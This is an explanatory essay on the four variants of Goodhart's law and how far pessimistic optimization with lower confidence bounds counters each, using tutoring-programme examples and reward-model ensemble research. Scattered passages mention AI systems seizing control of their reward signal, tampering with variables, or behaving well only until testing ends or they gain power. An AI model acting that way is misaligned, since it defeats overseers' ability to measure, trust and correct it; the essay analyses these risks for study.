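# Which variants of Goodhart's law can pessimistic optimization address?

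## What are the four variants of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the later wording about measures and targets to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. An example from the EA Forum is a university that promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish. Researchers may send flawed work to weak journals or cut one paper into three, which raises the count without adding knowledge.

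Pessimistic optimization is one possible defence against Goodhart's law. It subtracts an allowance for error from each option's score, then takes the option with the highest remainder. How far this helps depends on why the score and the goal diverged. In an online post of December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described four ways they can diverge, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) added simple models and several subtypes.

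### Goal, proxy and optimization

Let V(a) be the true goal, the value that option a really has for the person choosing. The person cannot see V when choosing, so they rely on a proxy U(a), a measured or predicted score. The letters differ between papers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), for example, uses U for the goal and V for the proxy.

The simplest way to optimize is to take the option with the highest U. Manheim and Garrabrant use a softer version, in which the chooser accepts every option with U(a) ≥ c and optimizes harder by raising the threshold c. Similarly, Majka and El-Mhamdi study E[V | U > m], the average true value among options that score above m, as m rises as far as it can. These methods all select from options that already exist. A person can also optimize by acting on the world to raise U, and the causal variant depends on this difference between selecting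 and acting.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimization makes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy collapse. This excludes cases where the proxy was never related to the goal.

### Regressional Goodhart

The model here is U(a) = V(a) + noise. The options with the highest U tend to have a high V, but they also tend to have noise that raised their scores. The winner's true value is therefore predictably lower than its score. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an estimate can be unbiased across all options and still be biased for the option picked because its estimate was the highest. Their example is a basketball team drafted on height alone. Height does help, but the team will play worse than someone would expect from its height. The shortfall depends on how much of the variation in U is noise.

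Garrabrant regards this as the mildest variant and the hardest to avoid, since every imperfect proxy has some of it. If the noise has the same distribution for every option and nothing else is wrong, the highest-scoring option is still the best bet, but the chooser should expect its true value to be lower than its score.

### Extremal Goodhart

People learn how a proxy relates to a goal from the cases they have seen. Options with record scores on the proxy are usually unlike those cases, so the relation may not hold for them. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk, so a trend line predicting basketball skill from height would have greatly overestimated his skill.

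Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In the one they call model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere but the chooser has fitted too simple a form of it. A straight line may fit well where the higher-order terms are small. Selecting by that line leads towards the options where the neglected terms are large. In the other version, a change in regime, the relation itself is different beyond some point:

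V = U + x where U ≤ t, and V = U + y where U > t.

Measured wind speed and damage have a relation of this kind when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond the gauge's design limits. More observations from the familiar range may eventually reveal a curve, though a narrow range makes this hard, but no number of observations below t will reveal y.

Garrabrant also gives a geometric illustration in which U and V are correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a large circle around the origin are possible. If we draw k points at random and keep the one with the highest U, its U and V both increase at first as k grows. When k becomes enormous, it lies near the place on the circle where U is greatest and V is zero. The correlation still holds among ordinary points, but the circle's boundary now determines which point has the highest U. Demski and Garrabrant find the extremal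 variant especially worrying because weak optimization may give no sign of what strong optimization will do.

### Causal Goodhart

In the causal variant, the proxy U correlates with the goal V because V causes U or because something else causes both. Raising U directly therefore doesn't change V. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of umbrellas, which are correlated with rain, but carrying one doesn't make it rain.

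This rests on a distinction in the theory of causation, which the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) sets out. Observing a variable's value gives information about its causes, but setting the value does not, because it cuts the variable off from those causes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where the chooser can break the link between goal and metric: a shared cause of both, a step between them, or the metric itself. A teacher who simply changes pupils' grades intervenes on the metric itself. They add that the chooser need not have misunderstood anything beforehand. A builder may have an accurate model of wind speeds, but building a large number of windmills can slow the wind enough to make the model wrong.

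Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart is to stop intervening and only select among existing cases those where the proxy is high. If the problem goes away, it was causal Goodhart. For example, selecting days with many umbrellas does find rainy days. Someone who picks between finished algorithms by their results on test inputs also avoids causal Goodhart, because picking an algorithm does not change how it performs. The other variants can still occur under selection alone. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a person who only selects can still go wrong by misunderstanding the causal structure, because the mistake shows up as extra noise or as a breakdown at the extremes. They count those cases as regressional or extremal.

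In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one, in which an agent that learns by trial and reward can tamper with a variable. If the agent doesn't tamper with it, the variable predicts an outcome that matters to the agent, but it does not reliably cause that outcome.

### Adversarial Goodhart

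The last variant requires a second agent that has its own goal W and knows someone else will use U to choose. This agent has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W, which would lower V when W and V compete for the same resources.

Manheim and Garrabrant show how little the agent may have to do. Let U = V + X, where X is an error that is negative as often as it is positive, and suppose the agent favours options with a high product W·X. Across all options, a high product is unrelated to a high W, because two negative numbers can produce it as easily as two positive ones. But the chooser then keeps only the options with high U, where X is mostly positive, and this selection makes a high product go with a high W.

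Incentives are a separate case. When a regulator pays an agent according to a metric U, the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus U, and it looks for the easiest way to raise the total. The traditional example is from colonial India, where British officials supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

Adversaries are also hard to notice in time, because an agent that intends to exploit the proxy does better to wait until testing is over. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants appear roughly in order as optimization grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal, and adversarial. Success against the earlier variants is therefore weak evidence of success against the later ones.

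### One example for all four

An education department has to choose a tutoring programme for its schools. For each programme it has an estimate of the gain in test scores, which is U(a). What it wants is lasting learning, V(a), meaning what pupils still know and can do long after the tutoring has ended. The four variants would look like this:

- **Regressional:** the programme with the best estimate owes part of its lead to luck, because its trial happened to draw pupils who were about to improve anyway.
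- **Extremal:** test gains and lasting learning rose together in all the ordinary programmes the department has studied, but the top-scoring programme is so intensive that pupils cram the material and soon forget it.
- **Causal:** pupils with high scores generally understand the subject better, so the department picks a programme that raises scores by drilling test technique, and understanding stays as it was.
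- **Adversarial:** tutoring companies find out how the department chooses and quietly keep weak pupils out of their trials.

Whether the causal variant applies depends on where the department got its evidence. When the department chooses a programme, it selects among programmes but also intervenes on pupils. If it learned that scores correlate with understanding by comparing untutored pupils, each programme is a new way of producing scores, and that correlation may not hold for it. If it learned this by comparing earlier programmes of the same kind, whose long-run results it knows, it is only selecting, and by Garrabrant's test it has no causal problem.

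### Reward models, ensembles and best-of-n

Most experiments relevant to pessimism involve language models, and the proxy is usually a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then fits a score r so that the probability of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

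An ensemble is a group of such models trained for the same task. The reason for using one, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026), is that if the members make different mistakes, an answer that only one member overrates will not win on the average score. Researchers also use the members' disagreement to measure uncertainty, and base the allowance that pessimism subtracts on that measure.

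In best-of-n, a language model writes n candidate answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimization. Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning retrains it to produce high-scoring answers.

### Disputes over the taxonomy

The four variants are defined in different ways. The regressional and extremal variants are defined by statistics, the causal one by causation, and the adversarial one by who else is involved. Categories defined this way are hard to show to be exhaustive, and these four overlap. For example, altering grades is causal Goodhart if the teacher who does it is the one who wants to measure learning, but adversarial if the teacher works under a school authority that uses the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the variants often occur together, and say that an adversary does its damage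 through the other three. Demski and Garrabrant leave open whether an AI system seizing control of its own reward signal is extremal, causal or a fifth type.

Some readers of Garrabrant's post find the "adversarial" category too broad to be very useful. It covers both an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height and an AI system that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise. Keeping the selection rule secret might work against the basketball player, but probably not against a far more capable system.

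Another objection is that nothing collapses in the "regressional" variant. If taller players are better on average all the way up, height is no worse a measure at the top than it was lower down. Majka and El-Mhamdi partly answer this by grading cases by outcome instead of mechanism. They call a case benign if the correlation between the measure U and the goal V falls to zero among the selected options while V itself keeps rising. This happens when the noise and the goal are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the noise. The correlation does collapse here, although a sceptic can reply that correlations shrink in any narrow range of scores. The grading is more useful for distinguishing this case from one where the noise has heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are not very rare, and the goal does not. Both cases are "regressional" because both add noise to a goal, but in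 the second the average V of the selected options stays below some ceiling however high the threshold goes. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this weak Goodhart.

Later work has drawn the boundary of the causal variant differently. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) classified their experiments by the taxonomy and described causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. In their example, long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long. A reward model learns to favour length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. By Garrabrant's test, this is not causal when the method is best-of-n, which only selects among answers already written. If longer answers in that pool are more informative on average, picking long ones also tends to pick informative ones. Reinforcement learning can teach the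 model to pad its answers, which is much closer to an intervention.

In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz proposes rebuilding the typology on the principle that every Goodhart failure comes from a mistaken belief about the causal links between an action, its target and the measurement. The mistake may be about which links exist (causal Goodhart), what form they take (extremal Goodhart), or how the random parts behave. Adversarial Goodhart becomes a case in which the world has changed between learning and acting. This scheme is tidier, but it puts a provider who games the department's rule in the same class as a change in the curriculum, even though only the gaming is a response to the rule.

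## What does a lower confidence bound guarantee, and on what condition?

Let w(a), the width, be the allowance for error that pessimistic optimization subtracts from the proxy score of option a. The lower confidence bound is then

L(a) = U(a) − w(a),

and the rule is to choose the option with the highest L. Let â be the option this rule picks, and let a* be the option with the highest true value, which the chooser has no way of identifying.

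### The guarantee, line by line

Suppose the proxy is never wrong by more than the width, so that |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ w(a) for every option a. Then

V(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ V(a*) − 2w(a*).

1. V(â) ≥ L(â), because the proxy overstates â by at most w(â), and the rule has already subtracted that much.
2. L(â) ≥ L(a*), because â has the highest L of all the options, and a* is one of them.
3. L(a*) ≥ V(a*) − 2w(a*), because the proxy understates a* by at most w(a*), and the rule then subtracts w(a*) again.

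This gives the chooser two guarantees. The chosen option is worth at least L(â), a number the chooser can see, and the loss from not having picked a* is at most twice the width of a*, whatever the widths of the other options. If the chooser had instead taken the option with the highest U, the same reasoning would limit the loss only to w(a*) plus the width of the option taken, and the chooser may know almost nothing about that option.

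Suppose for now that the education department wants only test gains. An intensive programme has an estimated gain of 3.0 months of progress, with a width of 2.5 because its trial was small. An ordinary programme has an estimate of 2.2 and a width of 0.5. The lower bounds are 0.5 and 1.7, so the department picks the ordinary programme and can count on 1.7 months. If the intensive programme was actually better, it could have been worth as much as 5.5 months, and the department has given up as much as 3.8. That is a large loss, though within the promised limit of 5.0.

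An error that is the same for every option invalidates the guaranteed minimum but doesn't change which option is chosen. If U is too high by a constant c everywhere, the lower bounds stay in the same order. Afrin and Shihab make this point about reward models, where an error common to all answers to a prompt inflates the chosen answer's score without making it a worse choice.

### Why the condition has to hold for every option at once

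Giving each option its own 95% interval is not enough. Among 1,000 options, we should expect about 25 whose true value lies below their interval. Their scores are inflated, so a search for high scores tends to find them.

The usual remedy is to widen all the intervals together. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study a choice among k options, where option i has nᵢ noisy observations and the noise has at most the spread of a standard bell curve. Their width is

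w(i) = √(2 log(k/δ) / nᵢ),

where δ is the chance of failure the chooser will accept. With 10 options, 100 observations each and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.33. With 1,000 options it rises only to about 0.45, so covering more options is fairly cheap as long as the errors behave this well. Search that reacts to its own results is harder to cover. Afrin and Shihab's bounds extend to it only if the errors stay centred and equally well behaved given everything the search has already seen.

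The best-known version of the guarantee comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner has a fixed record of past actions and rewards and cannot try anything new. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) require a width that, with high probability, covers the estimation error for every situation, action and time step at once. They prove that the loss is then at most twice the total width along the path the best policy would take. With a single decision and no changing situation, this bound is the 2w(a*) above. The proof does not assume that the record covers everything. Thin coverage of bad actions does not loosen the bound, but if the record covers the best path thinly, the bound becomes too loose to be useful.

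Jin and colleagues also say that pessimism eliminates "spurious correlation", by which they mean a correlation between the learner's choice of action and the error in its estimate of that action's value. In their example, every action is worth exactly zero and the learner averages the noisy rewards recorded for each. An action tried once has a much more variable average than one tried a hundred times, so the highest average may well belong to an action tried only once. The choice and the error are correlated because both depend on the same data. If the learner chose using separate data, the error in the chosen action's estimate would average out to zero. The problem is therefore close to regressional Goodhart. It is different from the problem of something that correlates with the goal without causing it, and removing it does not turn such a correlate into a cause. *False Correlation Reduction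 for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses "false correlation" in the same sense. It also uses Jin and colleagues' definition of a valid width, and adds that the remaining difficulty is to find one that is small enough.

Even with a valid width, pessimism is not the best rule for every problem. Xiao and colleagues show that choosing by the lower bound, the plain average or the upper bound gives nearly the same worst-case loss. Pessimism does well when the data thoroughly cover at least one good option, and optimism when they thoroughly cover the bad ones, which becomes the rarer case as the number of options grows.

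### Sampling error and systematic error

The condition |U(a) − V(a)| ≤ w(a) is about the true goal. A width that correctly describes how far U might be from some other quantity, such as the average test gain in a very large trial, doesn't satisfy it. Let Ū(a) be the value that U(a) would settle at if the chooser could collect unlimited data of the same kind. The error then splits into two parts:

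U(a) − V(a) = [U(a) − Ū(a)] + [Ū(a) − V(a)].

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and the second is systematic error, which does not. The scatter in the data shows how much U would vary from one sample to the next, so a width computed from that scatter normally covers only sampling error.

Suppose that w does cover the sampling error, and that the systematic error of option a is at most b(a). The same three steps now give

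V(â) ≥ V(a*) − 2w(a*) − b(a*) − b(â).

The last term is the systematic error of whichever option the rule picks. Pessimism removed the corresponding term for sampling error, w(â), but it does not remove this one, and the rule favours options with large upward errors. More data do not reduce this error. As the widths shrink towards zero, L(a) approaches Ū(a), and the pessimistic rule becomes ordinary maximization of a flawed proxy.

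In the tutoring example, suppose a much larger trial confirms that the intensive programme raises scores by 3.0 months and cuts the width to 0.1. The programme's lower bound is now 2.9, so the department switches to it. If pupils forget two of those three months within a year, the lasting gain is 1.0, far below the lower bound. The larger width in the small trial had kept the department from switching, but only by accident.

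Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys from 2021 with official counts of first COVID-19 vaccinations. The largest, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May it overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, with confidence intervals too narrow to see on a graph. A lower bound from that survey would have been far above the true figure. The 95% intervals from an online panel with about 1,000 responses per wave contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey in April was about as accurate as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people.

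Multiplying every width by the same safety factor would not reliably fix this. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman found that total error in American election polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what the reported margins implied, but *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) points out that this ratio does not generalize. Small, carefully designed surveys have wide margins and tend to have low total error, while huge surveys of whoever happens to respond have narrow margins and high total error. A fixed multiplier would therefore add the least width to the intervals that most need widening.

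### The worst case over an uncertainty set

The guarantee has a more general form, which does not require the error to be an interval around a score. Let M be an uncertainty set, a collection of models of the true goal, each of which assigns a value V_m(a) to every option. The lower bound is the worst value that any of them assigns:

L_M(a) = min over m in M of V_m(a).

The rule again picks the option with the highest bound. If the true goal V is one of the models in M, then V(â) ≥ L_M(â) ≥ L_M(a*), so the loss is at most V(a*) − L_M(a*), the gap between the best option's true value and the lowest value any model in M assigns it. The earlier version is the special case in which M contains every assignment of values within w(a) of U(a) for each option a.

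This argument holds whatever the source of the error. A set can include systematic error as easily as sampling error, provided that whoever constructs the set allows for it. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) does this for people who do not answer polls. If a share p of the population responds, and a share m of respondents supports a candidate, support in the whole population lies between mp and mp + (1 − p). It is at the lower end if no non-respondent supports the candidate, and at the upper end if all of them do.

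Dominitz and Manski apply this to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. In that poll, 1,532 registered voters took part, about 1.4% of those the pollsters called, and the reported margin of sampling error was 2.8 points. With no assumption about the people who didn't respond, the interval runs from roughly 1% to 99%. Calling more people at the same response rate would not narrow it. Only knowledge about the non-respondents would narrow it, and the paper shows how partial knowledge of their preferences does so.

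As this example shows, a wider set is more likely to contain the truth but gives a weaker limit on the loss. In the extreme, every option has the same terrible worst case, and the rule cannot choose between them. Somebody has to decide which errors are worth including, and the data cannot settle that for errors that leave no trace in them. So for each variant of Goodhart's law, we need to find out whether the usual way of building the set includes the error that the variant produces. Showing that some set would have included that error is a weak defence of pessimism.

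### How reward-model work builds its bounds

For reward models, the usual material for a bound is an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two pessimistic ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_k that the members give an answer:

- **The minimum:** use the lowest score in the ensemble.
- **The variance penalty:** use the mean score minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the designer sets λ.

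The minimum is a worst case over an uncertainty set made up of the k members. Its lower bound holds under a weaker condition than the general one, since no member has to be exactly right. Coste and colleagues note that it is enough for at least one member not to overestimate the true reward. The variance penalty has no such simple condition, because whether it subtracts enough depends on λ.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both from a single entropic formula. They treat the reward r of an answer as uncertain, with a probability distribution p, and imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q. The adversary pays for the change at a rate β, in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The worst the adversary can do is

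−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average under p. For an ensemble, this is the average over its members. When β is very large, changing the distribution costs too much and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the change is nearly free, the adversary puts all the weight on the harshest member, and the formula gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the result is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

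An ensemble of four reward models scoring two answers shows how the rules differ. Answer A gets 4, 4, 4 and 0, for a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. Answer B gets 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5, for a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.00 | A |
| Entropic, β = 10 | 2.84 | 1.99 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | 2.85 | 1.99 | A |
| Entropic, β = 1 | 1.33 | 1.88 | B |
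| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.88 | B |
| Entropic, β = 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.67 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 2 | −3.00 | 1.50 | B |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 1.50 | B |

At β = 1 the adversary moves about 95% of the weight for answer A onto the dissenting member. A mild variance penalty gives values close to those of the entropic formula, but at λ = 2 it gives answer A a value of −3, although no member scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores can justify that value. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, which give poor estimates of the finer features of a distribution. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five members.

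The entropic formula is also less cautious than the minimum whenever the members disagree. If the dissenting member is right and answer A is worth 0, the minimum is a valid lower bound, but the entropic value at β = 1 is 1.33, which is too high. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the reinforcement learning penalty for moving the language model away from its starting point. This choice does not ensure that the bound lies below the true reward. As they acknowledge, the bound is only as reliable as the distribution p.

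All of these rules adjust only for differences between the members. If every member raises its score for an answer by 3, then the mean, the minimum, the penalized mean and the entropic value all rise by 3. An answer that all four members score at 5 therefore gets a bound of 5 under every rule in the table, even if its true value is 1. The adversary cannot correct this, because the divergence is infinite if Q gives any weight to a score that p rules out. It can only reweight the scores already in the ensemble.

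### What the spread of an ensemble covers

How much error an ensemble can detect depends on how its members differ. Coste and colleagues trained theirs on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Such an ensemble may miss part of the sampling error as well as the systematic error, because every member learned from the same sample of human judgements, including whatever was unusual about it.

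Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for uncertainty estimates in general. They separate the variation caused by the training procedure from the variation caused by which dataset was drawn, and find that many methods capture only the first. Neither includes bias, the gap between the average prediction and the truth. In their demonstration, an ensemble of small neural networks is trained to fit a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. The data there have almost no noise, but regularization, which pushes training towards simple solutions, keeps the networks from fitting the oscillations. The networks all make similar errors, so the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty about its own predictions is low where they are systematically wrong.

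Some evidence suggests that this improves with scale. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide the avoidable error of language models into a "visible" part, which appears as disagreement within an ensemble, and an "invisible" part, which remains after the members pool their predictions. Both shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrank faster in all six series of models they fitted, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable error. The size of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error no model could avoid.

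The gain is largest when the members were trained separately, which is seldom true of reward-model ensembles. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained models together for part of the way and then let them diverge. According to their fitted curve, models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than independent models. They measured text prediction, so the figure may not hold for reward models. But when an ensemble is made by fine-tuning copies of one pretrained model, as Coste and colleagues' was, its members share nearly all of their training, and a confidence width based on their disagreement is likely to be too small.

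## Does pessimism help when the proxy is only noisy?

Regressional Goodhart should be the easiest variant for pessimism, because noise in a score is sampling error, which an ordinary confidence width measures. If noise is the proxy's only fault, then U = V + X, where U is the proxy score, V is the true value, and the noise X averages zero for every option and is unrelated to V. Pessimism might lead the chooser to a better option, or it might only give a less inflated estimate of the chosen option's value.

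### How far selection overstates value

If V and X are both normally distributed, and V has mean μ across the options, then

E[V | U = u] = μ + (u − μ) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

When a proxy is noisy, each extra point of score adds only a fraction of a point of expected value. Suppose tutoring programmes raise test scores by 6 points on average, their true gains have a standard deviation of 4, and each estimate has a standard error of 3. The fraction is 16/(16 + 9) = 0.64, so a programme with an estimated gain of 16 points has an expected true gain of 6 + 0.64 × 10 = 12.4 points, with the other 3.6 attributed to luck.

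The fraction is the same at every score, so under normal noise a higher score never predicts a lower value. In some experiments, the true quality of a language model's answers falls while the proxy score is still rising, so normal noise cannot be the whole explanation in those cases.

Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the formula to errors that are correlated with the goal. If c is the covariance of V and X, the fraction becomes

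(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

This fraction stays positive as long as the goal varies more than the error. If the error varies more and tends to be large where the goal is low, the fraction can be negative, in which case options with higher scores are worse on average.

Decision analysts call the gap between the winner's score and its true value the optimizer's curse, after *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the EA Forum's entry *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options, it would average about 2.0.

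The expected disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. According to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), when the true values are one standard error apart, the chooser picks the best of three options 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. At three standard errors apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

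In the example where every option is worth zero, the chooser is disappointed but has lost nothing, since no other choice would have been better. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that in general the optimizer's decisions may be fine, but a naive estimate of their value is too high.

### When the highest score is still the best choice

For pure regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant advises still taking the option with the highest score. This is right if the chooser has the same prior and the same noise distribution for every option, so that one curve relates score to expected value for all of them, and if that curve rises everywhere. It does if the noise is normal, or more generally if the logarithm of its density is concave.

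Pessimism cannot improve the choice when every option has the same width, because the rule subtracts the same amount from every score and leaves their order unchanged. Xiao and colleagues note that when two options have equal amounts of data, the pessimistic, optimistic and plain rules all pick the same one.

The advice can fail when the noise is unequal. Suppose individual pupils' gains have a standard deviation of 20 points. Programme A was tried on 400 pupils, so the standard error of its mean gain is 20/√400 = 1. Programme B was tried on 16, so its standard error is 20/√16 = 5.

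| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 400 | 16 |
| Mean gain (the proxy) | 10 | 14 |
| Standard error | 1 | 5 |
| Lower bound, width of two standard errors | 8 | 4 |
| Expected true gain, given the prior below | 9.8 | 9.1 |

Choosing by the highest score selects B, but choosing by the lower bound selects A if the bound's width is more than one standard error. At exactly one standard error, both lower bounds are 9. If both trials had 16 pupils, the lower bounds would be 0 for A and 4 for B, so both rules would select B.

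Noise is a worse problem when it varies between options and the chooser cannot tell which scores are unreliable. *AISC team report*, from a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, simulates this case with normally distributed errors, drawing each option's standard deviation at random. The expected true value first rises with the score, then falls back towards the average of all options, because an extreme score is mostly evidence that the option had very noisy measurements. According to a comment on the EA Forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, when reliability varies enough, the curse leads to predictably wrong choices as well as inflated forecasts. Pessimism can correct this only if the chooser has separate evidence of each option's reliability, such as the number of pupils in its trial. Using a single width for every option would again leave their order unchanged.

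### Bayesian shrinkage

The last row of the table comes from Smith and Winkler's own remedy for the curse, quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Their method starts with a prior distribution for the true values, updates it on the scores, and chooses the option with the highest posterior mean. For normal distributions, this means applying the formula above to each option with its own noise, which pulls every score towards the prior mean and pulls noisier scores further.

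If the prior mean is 6 and the prior standard deviation is 4, shrinkage keeps 16/17 of programme A's lead over the average, so A's estimate is 6 + 4 × 16/17 ≈ 9.8. It keeps only 16/41 of B's lead, so B's estimate is 6 + 8 × 16/41 ≈ 9.1. A ranks first under both shrinkage and pessimism, but these estimates are much closer together than the pessimistic scores of 8 and 4, and B still has about a 42% chance of being the better programme.

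Sometimes the two methods disagree. Suppose the department must choose between B and a programme C that raised scores by 5 points in a trial of 10,000 pupils. C's standard error is 0.2, so its lower bound is 4.6, which is higher than B's, and the pessimistic rule selects C. Shrinkage estimates C's effect at 5.0 points and B's at 9.1, and gives B about a 90% chance of being better. The pessimistic rule therefore selects a programme that is almost certainly below average, because its effect was measured more precisely. When data are scarce, shrinkage assumes that a programme is ordinary, whereas pessimism assumes that it is bad.

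This difference makes pessimism surprisingly costly when there are few options. Suppose the department repeatedly faces a pair of programmes drawn at random from the same prior, one with a standard error of 1 and the other with a standard error of 5. The average true gain of the chosen programme would be:

- 7.84 points with shrinkage
- 7.68 points with the highest score
- 6.97 points with the lower bound, using a width of two standard errors

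Picking at random would give 6. In this setting, pessimism loses about two-fifths of the benefit of choosing by score, because it picks the noisier programme only when that programme leads by more than 8 points.

The result changes when there are many options, say 100 programmes with each standard error. The highest score among the badly measured programmes averages about 22, but the programme with that score is worth only 12.3 on average. Among the well-measured programmes, the top score averages 16.3 and the programme with that score is worth 15.7 on average. A department that takes the highest score will nearly always choose the badly measured programme. The lower bounds average about 12.1 for that programme and 14.3 for the well-measured one, so a pessimistic department usually gets the better programme, as does one that uses shrinkage. The large benefit comes from combining unequal noise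 with a wide search, because the top score is more likely to belong to a badly measured option as the number of options grows.

In simulations without a prior, Xiao and colleagues found that the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems with two options, but pessimism did best on nearly all problems as the number of options grew towards 20. They also proved that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem. Pessimism is nearly optimal by a more specific standard, which allows larger losses on problems where the best option's value would be hard to estimate even if we knew which option it was.

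### Better choices and better forecasts

Shrinkage also forecasts the chosen option's value without selection bias. The scores determine the choice, so once they are known, the expected value of the chosen option is its updated mean. *AISC team report* derives this result and summarizes it as Bayes beating Goodhart. The chosen option may still turn out badly, but the chooser has no reason to expect it to fall short of the forecast.

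With a lower bound, the department can tell a finance ministry that programme A will probably gain at least 8 points, which is useful if overpromising has serious consequences. But 8 is too low as an estimate of what A will achieve, and a department that used it to compare tutoring with smaller classes would undervalue tutoring. The bound is also safe only if its width accounts for the number of options. Otherwise, the selected option's bound will still be somewhat overstated.

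Neither method is necessary if the only problem is the forecast. The department can choose the option with the highest score and then run a new trial of it, whose result will be free of selection bias. If it cannot collect new data, it can use statistical corrections. Andrews and Kitagawa construct confidence intervals that remain valid given that a particular option won. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of shrinkage in simulations and on real data at Meta. It reduced bias and produced more reliable intervals than existing methods, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. This is encouraging because the main weakness of shrinkage is its dependence on a prior.

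The result of shrinkage depends on the prior even in the small tutoring example. If the prior standard deviation is 5 instead of 4, the expected gains are 9.8 for A and 10.0 for B, so shrinkage selects B. The two programmes are then so close that choosing the wrong one loses little, but a badly wrong prior can lead to a large loss. *AISC team report* describes this problem as a second level of Goodhart's law, because a chooser who maximizes expected value under an approximate prior is again maximizing a proxy.

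Past results can supply the prior when there are enough of them. The variance of the estimates is the variance of the true gains plus that of the noise, so if earlier programmes' estimates had a standard deviation of 5 and standard errors of 3, the true gains had a standard deviation of about √(25 − 9) = 4. A department with fifty earlier trials can therefore use shrinkage with some confidence, and will usually do better than with pessimism. Without comparable past cases, a lower bound has the advantage of needing only the distribution of the noise. It also suits someone who cares much more about avoiding a loss than about missing an equally large gain, although they could build that preference into the Bayesian calculation instead.

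### Noise with heavy tails

All of this assumed normal noise, which makes huge errors extremely rare. Noise has a heavy tail if the probability of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the noise has a heavy tail, a width based on the variance can be much too small.

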